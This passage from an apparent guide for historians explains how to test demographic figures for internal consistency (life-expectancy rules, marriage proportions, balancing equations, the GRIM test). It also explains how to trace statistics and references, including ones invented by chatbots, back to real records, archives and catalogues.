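The rule can also give the wrong death rate when life expectancies are averaged. Suppose a town has 1,000 births a year and a life expectancy of 25, while the villages around it have 1,000 births a year in total and a life expectancy of 45. Their populations are 25,000 and 45,000, and their combined death rate is 28.6 per 1,000. The rule gives the same rate when applied to the average newborn's life expectancy of 35. But if a historian weights the two life expectancies by population, the average is 37.9 and the rule gives a death rate of 26.4. Cohen proves that this kind of average always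 gives too low a death rate unless all the places have the same life expectancy.

### Husbands and wives

The example town has equal numbers of adult men and women, with 70 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women married. If there are 1,000 of each, the town has 700 husbands but only 500 wives. At least 200 husbands must have wives who are not in the count.

The general test compares numbers of people:

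men × share of men married ≈ women × share of women married

Comparing only the percentages of men and women who were married can mislead. The Office of Population Censuses and Surveys' *Census 1981 Historical tables 1801-1981* (1982) shows that 55.4 percent of men and 51.9 percent of women aged 15 and over in England and Wales were married in 1861. Because women outnumbered men, these percentages represented almost equal numbers, 3.43 million husbands and 3.49 million wives. Wives outnumbered husbands in all twelve censuses in the tables, from 1861 to 1981, but never by much more than 2 percent.

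In the nineteenth century, wives outnumbered husbands mainly because some husbands were abroad. The 1861 census report, reproduced in Vision of Britain's *Conjugal Condition of the People*, gives the difference as 60,509. On census night, 186,021 husbands and 246,530 wives had spouses who were elsewhere. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 3,242,422 husbands and the same number of wives. The 1881 report, in Vision of Britain's *Condition as to Marriage, or Civil Condition*, adds that some women probably described themselves as wives without being legally married.

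Absent wives could explain the specimen if a fifth of the town's men had left wives elsewhere, as might happen in a garrison or mining camp. But the imbalance could be much smaller, even in a colony full of migrants. HCCDA's *Conjugal Condition, 1861-1901*, from an archive of colonial censuses, lists 88,840 husbands and 84,550 wives in Victoria, Australia, in 1861, a difference of 5 percent. By 1871 the numbers were almost equal.

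Age limits can also exclude one spouse from a table but not the other. Husbands in England and Wales in 1861 were on average 2.5 years older than their wives, so many young wives had husbands in an older age group. Among people aged 20 to 24, there were 321,200 wives and 191,600 husbands. A table that starts at 25 leaves out more wives than husbands, which could explain part of an excess of husbands.

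Polygyny, in which a man has several wives, makes wives outnumber husbands. It therefore can't explain the specimen, which has too many husbands.

A careless definition of "married" that includes widowers but not widows might explain the contradiction, because it would make the 70 percent too high. But 200 of the town's 1,000 men would then have to be widowers, compared with about 58 per 1,000 in England and Wales in 1861. People also misreport their marital status. The UN Population Division's *World Marriage Data 2019 Metadata* (2019) warns that a census may list separated or divorced people as single, especially when one person answers for the whole household.

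When unmarried people migrate, they change the percentages of men and women who are married, but not the numbers of husbands and wives. The 1881 report found a high proportion of unmarried men in counties such as Durham, which attracted young male workers. In counties such as Norfolk, the proportion of unmarried women was low because many had left to become servants. A text about such a place can be right to give very different married percentages for men and women, as long as it doesn't also give equal total numbers of men and women.

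### Average age at first marriage

Censuses seldom record when people married, but they often record how many are single at each age. In 1953 the demographer John Hajnal showed how to calculate an average age at first marriage from these proportions. The same calculation can test whether a text's marriage figures agree with each other.

The idea is to add up the years people spend single. This example uses proportions for women in England and Wales in 1861 from the Office of Population Censuses and Surveys.

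| Age | Single women per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 15–19 | 969 |
| 20–24 | 664 |
| 25–29 | 368 |
| 30–34 | 232 |
| 35–39 | 173 |
| 40–44 | 142 |
| 45–49 | 122 |
| 50–54 | 116 |

If a group of women went through life with these proportions, all of them would be single for their first 15 years. Between 15 and 20, 96.9 percent would be single, so they would spend an average of 5 × 0.969 years single in that period. Adding up the years for every age group from 15–19 to 45–49 gives 5 × 2.670 = 13.35 years. The average woman would spend 15 + 13.35 = 28.35 years single before she turned 50.

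This is not yet the average age at marriage, because it includes women who never marry. Averaging the last two rows gives 11.9 percent still single at 50. These women account for 0.119 × 50 = 5.95 of the 28.35 years. The remaining 22.40 years belong to the 88.1 percent who marry, so their average age at first marriage is 22.40 ÷ 0.881 = 25.4. As a formula:

average age at first marriage = (15 + 5S − 50N) ÷ (1 − N)

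S is the sum of the proportions single in the seven age groups from 15–19 to 45–49, and N is the proportion single at 50. *Current Status Life Tables* (2017), a university course handout, rearranges the same formula and gets 25.0 for Turkish men in 1990. Almost all of these men married, so the correction for N made little difference. For the English and Welsh women, leaving out the correction would give 28.4 instead of 25.4.

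The method gives sensible results where marriage records are available for comparison. The proportions for 1881 give average marriage ages of 25.3 for women and 26.6 for men. The 1881 report gives averages of 25.7 and 27.9 for people who married in 1871–80, but it includes remarrying widows and widowers, who tend to be older.

Suppose an AI-written article puts women's average age at first marriage at 28. It also says that 95 percent were single at 15–19, 50 percent at 20–24, 20 percent at 25–29, 12 percent at 30–34, and 10 percent in each age group from 35–39 to 45–49. The seven proportions add up to 2.07, so the formula gives an average age of (15 + 10.35 − 5) ÷ 0.9 = 22.6, more than five years below the article's figure of 28.

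A smaller disagreement may have an innocent cause, such as a population that doesn't fit the method's assumptions. The UN Population Division lists these assumptions, including constant marriage patterns and no first marriages before 15 or after 50. For the Nahua, an indigenous people of Mexico, *Demography, percents and averages* reports that half of girls aged 10 to 14 were already married or widowed. Their average age at marriage was 12.7, which a calculation starting at 15 cannot produce.

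Genuine figures can look impossible when a table compares different generations. In England and Wales in 1951, 13.3 percent of women aged 35–39 had never married, compared with 15.2 percent of those aged 45–49. This looks like an error because the share who have never married should fall as a generation ages. The share was lower in the younger group because more of those women had married than in the older generation.

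Migration matters most in small places. A resort with many unmarried servants would appear to have a late age of marriage, even if the servants later went home and married young.

### Births, deaths and migration

Changes in a population's size must match the people it gains and loses:

population at the end = population at the start + births − deaths + net migration

Net migration is the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave. The equation also works with rates. According to an open textbook from eCampusOntario, the growth rate equals the birth rate minus the death rate plus the net migration rate.

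Suppose a text gives a town a birth rate of 30 and a death rate of 35 per 1,000 for 50 years. Without migration, the town would lose 5 people per 1,000, or 0.5 percent, each year. If it started with 2,000 people, it would have about 1,560 after 50 years (2,000 × 0.995⁵⁰), a fall of about 22 percent. If the text says that the population stayed at 2,000, about 10 more people must have arrived than left each year.

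Many texts leave out migration, so the equation often gives a migration figure for the reader to judge instead of a contradiction. Suppose a town grows from 2,000 to 2,600 people in 50 years, with 3,200 births and 3,500 deaths. It would have had to gain a net 900 migrants, or 18 a year, which is plausible for a market town. If the text also says that people were leaving the town in large numbers, either that claim or at least one of the figures is wrong.

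Parish registers miss some births and deaths, so the equation is less exact when it uses them. Both population figures must also cover the same area, because a town can gain thousands of people overnight by absorbing a suburb.

Census totals also contain errors. The Office of Population Censuses and Surveys estimated that the 1981 census missed about 100,000 people in England and Wales. That was only 0.2 percent of the population, but about a quarter of the recorded increase since 1971, which was 405,112. The definition of the population also changed. The censuses from 1801 to 1831 left out the army, the navy and merchant sailors, while those from 1851 included the armed forces at home.

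Two correct sources can also give different yearly growth rates for the same change. The population of England and Wales grew by 14.36 percent between 1871 and 1881. Dividing by ten gives a simple rate of 1.44 percent a year. The compound rate, which allows for growth on top of earlier growth, is 1.35 percent. The Office of Population Censuses and Surveys used compound yearly rates in its 1961 and 1971 volumes and switched to simple rates in 1981.

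### Percentages, subtotals and units

The shares of people who are single, married, widowed and divorced should add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding, which can put each share off by up to half a unit. In 1861, for example, 226 of every 1,000 men aged 30 to 34 in England and Wales were single, 755 were married and 20 were widowed, which adds up to 1,001. The UN Population Division notes that some countries also round figures at random to protect privacy, so the totals may not match.

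Larger gaps usually mean a mistake. Vision of Britain's online copy of the 1881 report gives the number of people per 1,000 who were unmarried, married and widowed in large towns and in the countryside. The figures for nearly every group add up to exactly 1,000, but those for townsmen of all ages (612, 337 and 31) add up to 980, and those for townsmen aged 55 to 64 (73, 733 and 154) add up to 960. One wrong digit would explain each gap, if 612 should be 632 and 733 should be 773. These look like errors in copying a genuine table.

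An overall average must lie between the averages of its parts. If men have a life expectancy of 34 and women of 36, the figure for everyone can't be 38. This rule applies only when the parts cover the whole population. In the 1881 table, 586 per 1,000 women in the large towns were unmarried and 588 in the countryside, but the national figure was 592. These figures don't contradict each other, because the table left out many smaller towns and much of northern England.

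A subtotal can't be larger than its total. If a town has a birth rate of 35 per 1,000 people and an infant mortality rate of 200 per 1,000 births, then infants alone account for 35 × 0.2 = 7 deaths per 1,000 people. A crude death rate of 6 would be impossible in a stable year, and a rate of 9 would leave only 2 deaths per 1,000 people for everyone aged one or older.

Mistakes in units often change a figure by a factor of ten. An infant mortality rate of 200 per 1,000 is 20 percent, and a crude death rate of 28.6 per 1,000 is 2.86 percent. A reported death rate of 28.6 percent in a normal year is probably a rate per 1,000 mislabeled as a percentage.

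A less obvious error is to compare marriage rates that count different things. The 1881 report gives a rate of 16.2 per 1,000 for 1871–80, but it counts the people who married. Counting weddings gives 8.1. If a text compares the older figure with a modern rate based on weddings, the change in definition alone will make the rate appear to halve.

### The GRIM test

In the specimen, 20 families have an average of 2.37 children. The total number of children must be a whole number, but 20 × 2.37 = 47.4. With 47 children the average would be 2.35, and with 48 it would be 2.40, so no possible total gives 2.37.

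Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, developed this check for psychology articles. The name stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", and the test has four steps:

1. Multiply the average by the number of cases.
2. Round the result to the nearest whole number.
3. Divide by the number of cases, and round to as many decimal places as the original average.
4. Compare the answer with the original average. If they differ, the average fails.

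The test works best for small groups. With 20 families, only 20 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so an average with random decimals has an 80 percent chance of failing. With 75 families the chance is 25 percent, and with 100 or more, nearly every average passes. The test is more likely to catch an error when there are several averages to check. Brown and Heathers calculate that six wrong averages for 75 cases have only a 17.8 percent chance of all passing.

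The same method works for percentages and death rates, often with larger groups. A percentage given to one decimal place can fail the test with up to about 1,000 cases. Brown and Heathers leave it to the reader to show that 29.1 percent of 847 people is impossible. It is impossible because 246 people make 29.0 percent and 247 make 29.2 percent. A parish with 60 births can't have an infant mortality rate of 187 per 1,000, because 11 deaths give a rate of 183 and 12 give 200.

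This check requires the correct number of cases. If the historian knew the number of children in only 19 of the 20 families, the average could be 45 ÷ 19 = 2.37, the figure in the specimen. Missing records are common in family reconstitution, so the reader should try slightly smaller numbers of cases before calling an average impossible.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes other ways the test can mislead. The test doesn't work on ages with fractions of a year, which are common when historians calculate ages from baptism and marriage dates. It also fails if each person's score is already an average. Critics of one psychology study found several averages that seemed impossible, but each participant's score combined two or three ratings. Some of the averages became possible once the calculation allowed for this.

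Rounding rules can also matter. Seventeen children in 8 families average exactly 2.125, which most people round to 2.13. Some software rounds it to 2.12, so Brown and Heathers accept either figure.

A failed test doesn't prove that anyone invented the data. Of the 71 psychology articles that Brown and Heathers could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received 9 sets. All 9 confirmed at least one error, but only 2 articles needed extensive corrections.

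### Why consistent figures may still be false

Genuine historical data can contradict themselves because the people who collected them made mistakes. In 1891 some English and Welsh census-takers confused males and females when filling in a new type of book, and officials had to adjust the totals. The 1881 report found that husbands were 2.2 years older than wives at marriage but 2.4 years older among all married people. According to the report, the gap should have been smaller among all married people, since marriages with a large age gap tend to end sooner through death. It suggested that women understated their ages more as they grew older.

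Rounding can hide a contradiction as well as create one. A birth rate of 30.4 per 1,000 and a death rate of 29.6 both round to 30, so a reader might conclude that the population was constant. At the unrounded rates, it would grow by 4 percent over 50 years without migration.

Passing every test is weak evidence that a figure is real. Demographers can produce a complete and consistent table of death rates from very little information. Many countries lack reliable records of adult deaths, so Clark (2018), in *A General Age-Specific Mortality Model*, uses the share of children who die before their fifth birthday to estimate death rates at every age. The method relies on patterns in countries with good records, and its estimates are useful where nothing better exists. But life expectancies calculated from such a table will satisfy the formulas above even if nobody in the country counted adult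 deaths.

A language model with a calculator could do the same with an invented infant mortality rate. If it changed life expectancy at birth in the specimen to 29.7, the specimen's three mortality figures would agree but still be fabricated.

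## Tracing a figure to records that could have produced it

Because invented figures can agree with one another, a reader who doubts a statistic has to look for the records behind it. The search has four steps:

1. Work out who could have counted this, when, and for which population.
2. Find the earliest source that gives the figure.
3. Check that the source's definition matches the claim.
4. Compare the figure with an established series.

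The first step doesn't require access to the source. Suppose a chatbot states that 14.2 percent of Swedish women in 1650 never married. To count them, someone would have had to list women across the country with their ages and marital status. *About Mortality Data for Sweden* (Glei, Lundström and Wilmoth) dates the decree that made every Swedish parish keep registers to 1686, and the systematic collection of national statistics to 1749. The 14.2 percent is therefore either a later historian's estimate or a fabrication.

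Records may exist but cover the wrong people. Young and Russell, in *A Study of the Longevity of Males at Different Periods*, used the *Dictionary of National Biography* and *Burke's Peerage* to study British lifespans from the sixteenth century onwards. The *Dictionary* lists people who became notable, nearly all of them as adults, and *Burke's* lists titled families, so neither can supply a life expectancy at birth for the whole population.

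The second step often starts with a compilation. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* has figures going back to 1543. According to its notes, country figures before 1950 come from the Human Mortality Database and a 2015 compilation by Zijdeman and colleagues. The database starts in 1751, so a figure for 1543 must come from the 2015 compilation, and the reader still has to find the study behind it. For England, that study is almost certainly the Cambridge Group's. Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, calls England the only country with robust national estimates of life expectancy for the last 500 years. If the search ends at a web page with no source, the figure remains unconfirmed.

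Units can differ even between two articles by the same historian. Davenport's 2020 article gives infant deaths per 1,000 births, while Davenport (2021), in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, gives them per 100. The second article gives Liverpool's rate in the 1850s as 24 percent. A model that copied the 24 and added the usual "per 1,000" would understate the city's infant mortality tenfold.

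The fourth step has to use similar places for comparison. Davenport puts infant mortality in the mid-eighteenth century at about 180 per 1,000 nationally and 300 to 400 in London. In four market towns with 2,000 to 3,000 people, including Alcester, the rate was 209 to 270 between 1675 and 1749, and in the most remote rural parishes it was below 100. A rate of 240 for a market town therefore looks too high against the national figure but falls within the range for the four towns. The specimen town's rate of 200 is also believable by this test, although the town does not exist.

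### Why an early national rate needs a method

Davenport explains that before the nineteenth century, England had no routine count of its population and no central reporting of births and deaths. A national death rate for 1650 therefore requires estimates of both the deaths and the population. A genuine estimate has authors, a set of records and a method that other researchers can examine.

For England, one such method is generalized inverse projection. It finds the series of population sizes and age structures that best fits the estimated yearly births and deaths and agrees with later censuses. Yearly death totals don't show ages at death, so the researchers took the pattern of deaths by age from family reconstitutions.

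A calculation like this can produce a life expectancy with a decimal place, so precision alone does not make an early figure suspicious, but it is suspicious if nobody can name the method used.

### The main reference series

| Series | Coverage | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Human Mortality Database | 49 populations, mostly in rich countries; Sweden from 1751 | Mainly registered deaths and population counts |
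| Cambridge Group | England from 1541 to 1871 | Estimates from parish registers and censuses |
| Census microdata | Surviving entries for individuals, in many countries | Answers to a census or similar listing |
| UN *World Population Prospects* | Nearly every country from 1950 | Registration where it is good enough, models elsewhere |

Sweden's series is the oldest in the Human Mortality Database, but the database advises caution with the figures for 1751 to 1860. Glei and colleagues report that too many deaths fall in age groups starting with a multiple of ten, such as 40–44, because people rounded their ages. They also found an implausible number of deaths recorded at ages over 100. The original tables used five-year age groups, which the database splits into single years by calculation, so its death rate for women aged 63 in 1760 is partly an estimate. Glei and colleagues recommend using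 the five-year or ten-year tables instead, especially before 1800.

*Clustering Country-Level All-Cause Mortality Data* (de Araújo, Gormley and Murphy, 2025) points out that the database covers few poor countries. The UN series covers nearly all of them, but not always from recorded deaths. *Characterising mortality dynamics across countries and time using a multi-stage clustering approach* (de Araújo, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the series labels each country's sources "Empirical" or "Model-based". In the model-based countries, the data are so sparse or poor that most of the death rates come from standard patterns. The study excluded those countries and any with fewer than a million people, which left 94 countries. It also used data only from 1960 onward because the quality of the earliest data is uncertain.

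A UN figure that comes from a model is still a real estimate made by a known method. But a text that cites this UN series for life expectancy in 1930 must have the source wrong, because the series starts in 1950.

Census microdata are the answers recorded for individual people, not the totals a census office published. Researchers can use them to calculate figures that nobody produced at the time, such as the proportion of people in one town who had never married. The Mosaic project, for example, gathers surviving census records from different parts of Europe. The records survive unevenly, and each listing describes a population at one date, with ages and marital statuses as people reported them.

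### Hajnal's marriage pattern

Marriage figures are usually compared with a pattern that John Hajnal described in 1965. He argued that for at least two centuries, up to 1940, people in most of Europe married late and a large share never married. *European Marriage Patterns and their Implications* (2023) quotes his description of this pattern as "unique or almost unique in the world".

Hajnal placed the European marriage pattern west of a line from St Petersburg to Trieste. According to *The European Marriage Pattern*, an encyclopedia article, three-quarters of women west of the line were unmarried at 25, while three-quarters of those east of it were married by that age, a contrast that lasted until at least 1900. Historians usually count a population as following the pattern if women first marry at an average age above 23 or 24 and more than 10 to 15 percent never marry.

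Later research found exceptions to the map. Dennison and Ogilvie (2014), in *Does the European Marriage Pattern Explain Economic Growth?*, collected 4,705 observations of marriage and households in 39 countries from 365 studies. They compared countries after adjusting for period, type of place and research method. Women married late in Slovenia and Bohemia, both in Slavic Europe, and early in parts of France. High proportions never married in Portugal, Spain and Malta, where Hajnal had expected nearly everyone to marry. England was not an extreme case, since women married significantly later in 11 other countries, including Denmark, where the difference was 2.36 years.

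The pattern also changed over time. Finland fitted it around 1900, but Lutz and Pitkanen's *Tracing Back the Eighteenth Century "Transition" in Finland* cites evidence of a major change in Finnish marriage in the second half of the eighteenth century. A Finnish figure from 1900 is therefore a poor guide to 1700.

Dennison and Ogilvie's averages would be easy to misquote. Their table lists an average marriage age of 27.7 for Slovenian women, based on nine observations, and a proportion never married of 0.1 percent, based on one. Only 11 percent of the whole collection describes entire countries, while 53 percent describes individual communities. A model that presented either number as Slovenia's national figure would be citing a real source but misreporting what the number measured.

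The evidence for England is much fuller. The University of Cambridge, summarising Campop's research, reports that women married in their mid-20s on average. Since 1550 the average has fallen below 24 only in a few decades of the early 1800s and during the baby boom of the 1950s and 1960s. A claim that English women married at an average age of 17 in 1700 needs very strong evidence.

### A sound figure: life expectancy in early modern England

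The claim that English life expectancy at birth was between 35 and 40 years from 1600 to 1800 is a good one to test because it is often repeated and many readers find it hard to believe.

Since nobody took a census until 1801, the figure must be an estimate. Davenport and Oeppen give the range and refer readers to the 1997 book on family reconstitution by Wrigley and three colleagues. Oeppen also lists Wrigley and Schofield's 1981 book, *The Population History of England 1541–1871*. Both books describe their records and methods, so the figure can be traced to research that could have produced it.

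The figure is also clearly defined. It covers both sexes and the whole country, and is based on the death rates of a given period, as life expectancies usually are. Tracking the people born in a particular year through their lives would give a different average.

Thornber's *The Population of England from 1691 to 1871* reproduces figures for single years from a book by Peter Laslett, which give detail that the range leaves out. The last column is 1,000 divided by life expectancy, the rule from the previous section.

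| Year | Life expectancy at birth | Deaths per 1,000 people | Deaths predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1691 | 34.9 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| 1721 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 30.8 |
| 1751 | 36.6 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| 1781 | 34.7 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 1811 | 37.6 | 25.6 | 26.6 |

The death rates fit the life expectancies well, but the 1721 figure is 2.5 years below the supposed minimum of 35. Oeppen gives a wider range of 30 to 40 for 1551 to 1841, and Davenport describes a fall from 37–40 years in the early seventeenth century to lower levels between about 1650 and 1740. "35 to 40" therefore fairly summarizes the usual level, but individual years can fall outside it. If a chatbot gave 37.2 for 1721, the figure would be within the range but nearly five years too high.

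Laslett co-founded the Cambridge Group, and these numbers are almost certainly the group's own, so they do not independently confirm its work. The close match between the group's national estimates and its family reconstitutions is at most partly independent confirmation, because the age patterns in the later estimates came from the reconstitutions.

Official registration, which began in 1837, is a better test. Davenport found that the parish estimates of infant mortality, mortality at ages 5 to 14 and life expectancy at 25 were very consistent with the official figures that followed. For children aged one to four, however, the official death rates were significantly higher than the parish estimates.

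Wrigley and others think that more young children really did die after 1820. But the reconstitutions left out large towns, where young children were most at risk, so the parish estimates may have been too low all along. Life expectancy among London's Quakers, a fairly prosperous group, was as low as 21 in 1700–49. *Health inequality in Britain before 1750* objects that reconstitution misses families who moved away and lumps different social classes together.

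The statistical handbook *Sweden* gives a Swedish life expectancy of 35.2 years for 1755–75, based on recorded deaths. This can't prove the English figure, but it makes a level in the mid-30s easier to believe. The English claim passes if the writer presents it as an estimate of the general level and acknowledges that it may be slightly too high.

### Circular sourcing

A search for other pages with the same number can mislead, because they may all have copied it from one place. In circular sourcing, writers repeat an unsupported figure until the repetitions look like confirmation. For example, a chatbot might invent a death rate that a local history website then publishes. A second chatbot finds the website and cites it, and an article cites the second chatbot's answer. The rate now appears in several places, and the second chatbot's citation leads to a real page that contains it.

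For generations before chatbots existed, writers stated that Europe's witch hunts had killed nine million people. The number goes back to Gottfried Christian Voigt, an official in the German town of Quedlinburg. In 1784 he extrapolated from the executions in the town's records to all of Europe over many centuries and arrived at 9,442,994.

Behringer (1998), in *Neun Millionen Hexen* ("Nine Million Witches"), reports that after a quiet period in the early nineteenth century, the figure resurfaced during the *Kulturkampf*, the German state's conflict with the Catholic Church in the 1870s. It later appeared in Nazi politics, feminist writing and journalism. Because these writers had very different aims, their agreement could look like independent support.

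Historians who worked from trial records reached far lower totals. Dillinger (2019), in *Germany*, puts executions in the German lands at almost 25,000, about half of all those in Europe. That implies a European total of around 50,000, so the famous figure was about 180 times too high.

The first step of the search would have raised doubts, since no authority kept a count for the whole of Europe. A reader can detect the copying by sorting the pages by date and tracing each one to its source. If ten pages all lead to Voigt, they amount to a single piece of weak evidence.

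### Collecting data on 571 past states

An invented event or number can also spread through a research database, where later scholars may assume it has been checked. The team behind the Seshat databank, which supplied the questions for the HiST-LLM test, faced this risk when it used language models to collect data on unrest.

The Seshat team had a practical reason to try them. Zsambok (2026) explains in *Persuasively Wrong* that gathering data by hand from scattered historical reports takes years. Collaborators at the University of Hong Kong had hired more than 100 research assistants to build one archaeological database, and the Seshat team could not afford to do the same. *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (2024) describes an earlier Seshat collection, which covered 168 crises.

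The new project was far larger. The models searched for events such as assassinations, civil wars and rural uprisings in 571 states and other political units, from the 31st century BCE to the present century (Holder 2026, *Unravelling Hallucinations*). The researchers wanted to identify the periods when these states were breaking down (Reddish 2026, *The Feverish Library*).

People then had to check what the models had produced. Holder, a research assistant, writes about that work, and Reddish's subtitle is "how (not) to do history with LLMs". Even ten events per state would make 5,710 events to trace. *When ripples become tidal waves* (2026), a feature from April, reports that the team still uses AI to help collect and classify historical data.

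Research on similar tasks suggests that models do badly at compiling lists of events from documents. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025), the lists that models compiled from news reports agreed poorly with experts' judgments. When a report summarised several events, GPT-4o-mini could record details of the wrong one. Human annotators agreed with one another more when they could see a model's suggested details, though they may sometimes have agreed on the model's mistake.

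Models also make errors when they work directly from historical records. *LLM Agents for Interactive Exploration of Historical Cadastre Data* (2025) tested a system that answers questions about old property records from Venice. The researchers checked 79 answers that stayed the same when the system repeated the task, and 12, or 15 percent, were wrong. One question asked how many buildings had changed from homes to businesses between 1740 and 1808. The system searched for *negozio* and *ufficio*, later words for a shop and an office, but the historical term was *bottega*. A search like that can miss shops and produce a wrong count even when the records are authentic.

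## Checking a reference by hand and with software

A reader who wants to trace a figure to its records usually starts with the reference beside it, and may spend hours looking for a work that doesn't exist. These five steps start with the quickest checks.

1. Enter the identifier in a browser. If it opens the cited work, the work exists. If it fails or opens something else, the identifier is wrong, but the work may still be real. A missing DOI means little. In the test set for *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, only 70 percent of the highly cited AI papers had one.
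2. Compare every field with the record that opens, from the authors and title to the volume and page numbers. A mismatch usually means an error in the reference or the record, but a preprint and the later journal article can have different years and even different titles.
3. Search for the exact title in quotation marks. A result from a publisher or a library catalogue is good evidence that the work exists, while a result from another reference list shows only that someone else cited it. One wrong word in the title can defeat the search, so try again with a few distinctive words and the author's surname.
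4. Look at the author's list of publications and the journal's table of contents. The table of contents is the stronger evidence, because an issue contains a fixed set of articles. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined a reference to a paper that supposedly began on page 36 of a conference's 2020 proceedings. No paper begins on that page. An author's own list may be out of date, or belong to someone with the same name.
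5. Open the work and find the passage. Only this step can reveal an unsupported citation. Search for the figure in other forms too, since a table may give 240 per 1,000 as 24 percent, and check that it covers the right place and period. If you can't find it, look for another edition before deciding that the source lacks the claim. Finding the figure shows that the source contains it, not that the source is right.

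A living author can sometimes confirm whether they wrote a cited work. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that John Skrentny, a professor in San Diego, denied writing an article that the editorial attributed to him and said he had never submitted anything to the cited journal.

The Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023) describes a search that took much longer. A researcher had asked for a 1970s journal article by a noted scholar of American legal history. The journal, issue and date were real, but librarians could not find the article in the printed or digital journal. They also searched online indexes, the journal database JSTOR, the worldwide library catalogue WorldCat, old printed indexes and the endnotes of the scholar's books.

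Only a 300-word history piece on a news website cited the article. Its style resembled ChatGPT's, and two of its three listed sources did not exist. Rebecca Schneider, the librarian who wrote the account, concluded that reading this piece carefully should have been the first step. Knowing where a reference came from helps a reader decide how much effort to spend on it.

### Books, chapters and works in other languages

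These steps work best for recent journal articles in English, but historians also cite many older books, which often have no DOI or ISBN. *Predictable Confabulations* reports that OpenAlex, which many checking programs search, undercounts books and informally published reports compared with Google Scholar.

For a book, the best places to look are WorldCat and the national library of the country where it was published. The reader should compare the author and publisher as well as the title. When Schneider asked ChatGPT for a sourced article on the singer Ella Fitzgerald, one of the four sources had the right author and title but the wrong publisher. Another credited a children's book to the wrong author, and the other two were invented. A search by title alone would have found the first two books but missed the errors in the references. A wrong year is weaker evidence of fabrication, because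 it may belong to a reprint, which may also have different page numbers.

Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media in *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* that library users had been requesting invented books since late 2022. If a title is missing from the library's own catalogue, Kristan searches WorldCat. In an extract on beSpacific, a legal research website, Kristan says a title missing from WorldCat may be something libraries don't catalogue, such as a home-made magazine, but a supposedly ordinary book should be there. By that reasoning, WorldCat should list a parish history from a large publisher but may not list a local society's pamphlet.

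Library catalogues often list an edited book without its chapters, so checking a chapter means finding the book and then its contents page. A model can credit a real historian with a chapter in a real book they didn't contribute to, and a search for the book alone would not catch this.

Searching for an English title may not find a work in another language. A search only for "Nine Million Witches" could miss Behringer's article on the witch-hunt figure, which is titled *Neun Millionen Hexen*. It also helps to try names with and without accents, and in different spellings if the original uses another alphabet.

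### Checking an archive reference

Archive documents are harder to check because there is often only one copy. The reader's main tool is the finding aid, in which an archive describes a collection and lists its series, boxes or files. Suppose an article cites "Ashcombe Record Office, P47/13/60, list of inhabitants, 1695". In this invented example, P47 is the parish, 13 is the series and 60 is the file. The reader can check the reference one part at a time:

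- Does the record office exist, and is P47 the right parish?
- Does series 13 contain lists of inhabitants? If it contains apprenticeship papers, the reference is doubtful.
- Does the series go up to 60? If the finding aid lists only files 1 to 24, no file in the current list matches the reference.
- Do the dates fit? A file described as covering 1740 to 1760 is unlikely to contain a list from 1695.

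A match on all four points shows that the file exists, but the list may still not be in it, because many finding aids describe a whole file or box rather than each document. To confirm that it is, the reader has to see the document or ask for a copy. A mismatch doesn't prove that a model invented the reference, because archives sometimes renumber their collections, and a reference in an older book may have been right when the book came out. An archivist may have a table that converts old numbers to new ones.

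For references to its own archives, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Important notice* suggests starting with the official catalogue and published research that cites the same records. It adds that a reference may also be untraceable because it is incomplete or because another institution holds the document. *AI for Archival Research?*, from the Hagley Museum and Library in the United States, asks researchers to check anything they find through AI against Hagley's finding aids and catalogues.

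### Requests for records that never existed

The Red Cross published its notice in late 2025 because chatbots were sending people to its archives with false references. According to the notice, chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even online platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* cites the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, neither of which exists. The Red Cross also said that if nobody can find a record, that does not mean the organization is withholding it.

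The Library of Virginia told Vergano that ChatGPT had generated an estimated 15 percent of the reference questions it received by email. Only some of these questions contained false citations, so requests for non-existent records must make up a smaller share. Some requests are for historical documents that a chatbot has wrongly placed in the library's collections, according to a later post by the library.

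Sarah Falls, who oversees the library's work with researchers, said it is much harder for staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. They can look for a journal article in the printed issue, but they may have to search every box where a letter could be. The library planned to ask researchers to check their sources first and to say if a source came from AI. Falls expected it would also have to limit the time staff spend on verification.

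### Why a Google Scholar entry is not proof

Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, lists some papers that are unreliable and others that do not exist.

In 2024, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* reported a search for papers containing either of two stock phrases from ChatGPT's replies, such as "as of my last knowledge update". The researchers found 227 papers and judged that 139 involved deceptive or undisclosed use of ChatGPT or a similar program. Of these, 89 were in journals that the main academic indexes leave out, but 19 were in indexed journals. Google Scholar listed them all as ordinary results. The search could catch only papers that still contained one of the phrases, so it doesn't show how common such papers were. All 139 papers exist, so a citation to one of them could pass all five steps.

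Google Scholar can also list works that don't exist. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Aaron Tay, explains that when Google Scholar finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION". This is useful for a genuine book that exists only in print, but a false reference can get an entry in the same way, and other authors may then find it and cite it.

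Tay describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so the mistake may have started with a person, although Tay doubts the dates are reliable. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh appears to be one of the paper's supposed authors. Williamson has used Google Scholar to trace citations to a phantom article, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026).

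A citation count is therefore no evidence that a work exists. A reader can instead look for a link from the entry to a publisher, a library or the text itself. Tay notes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't seem to create entries from references alone, but their software may attach a false reference to a real paper with a similar title.

### How many references to check

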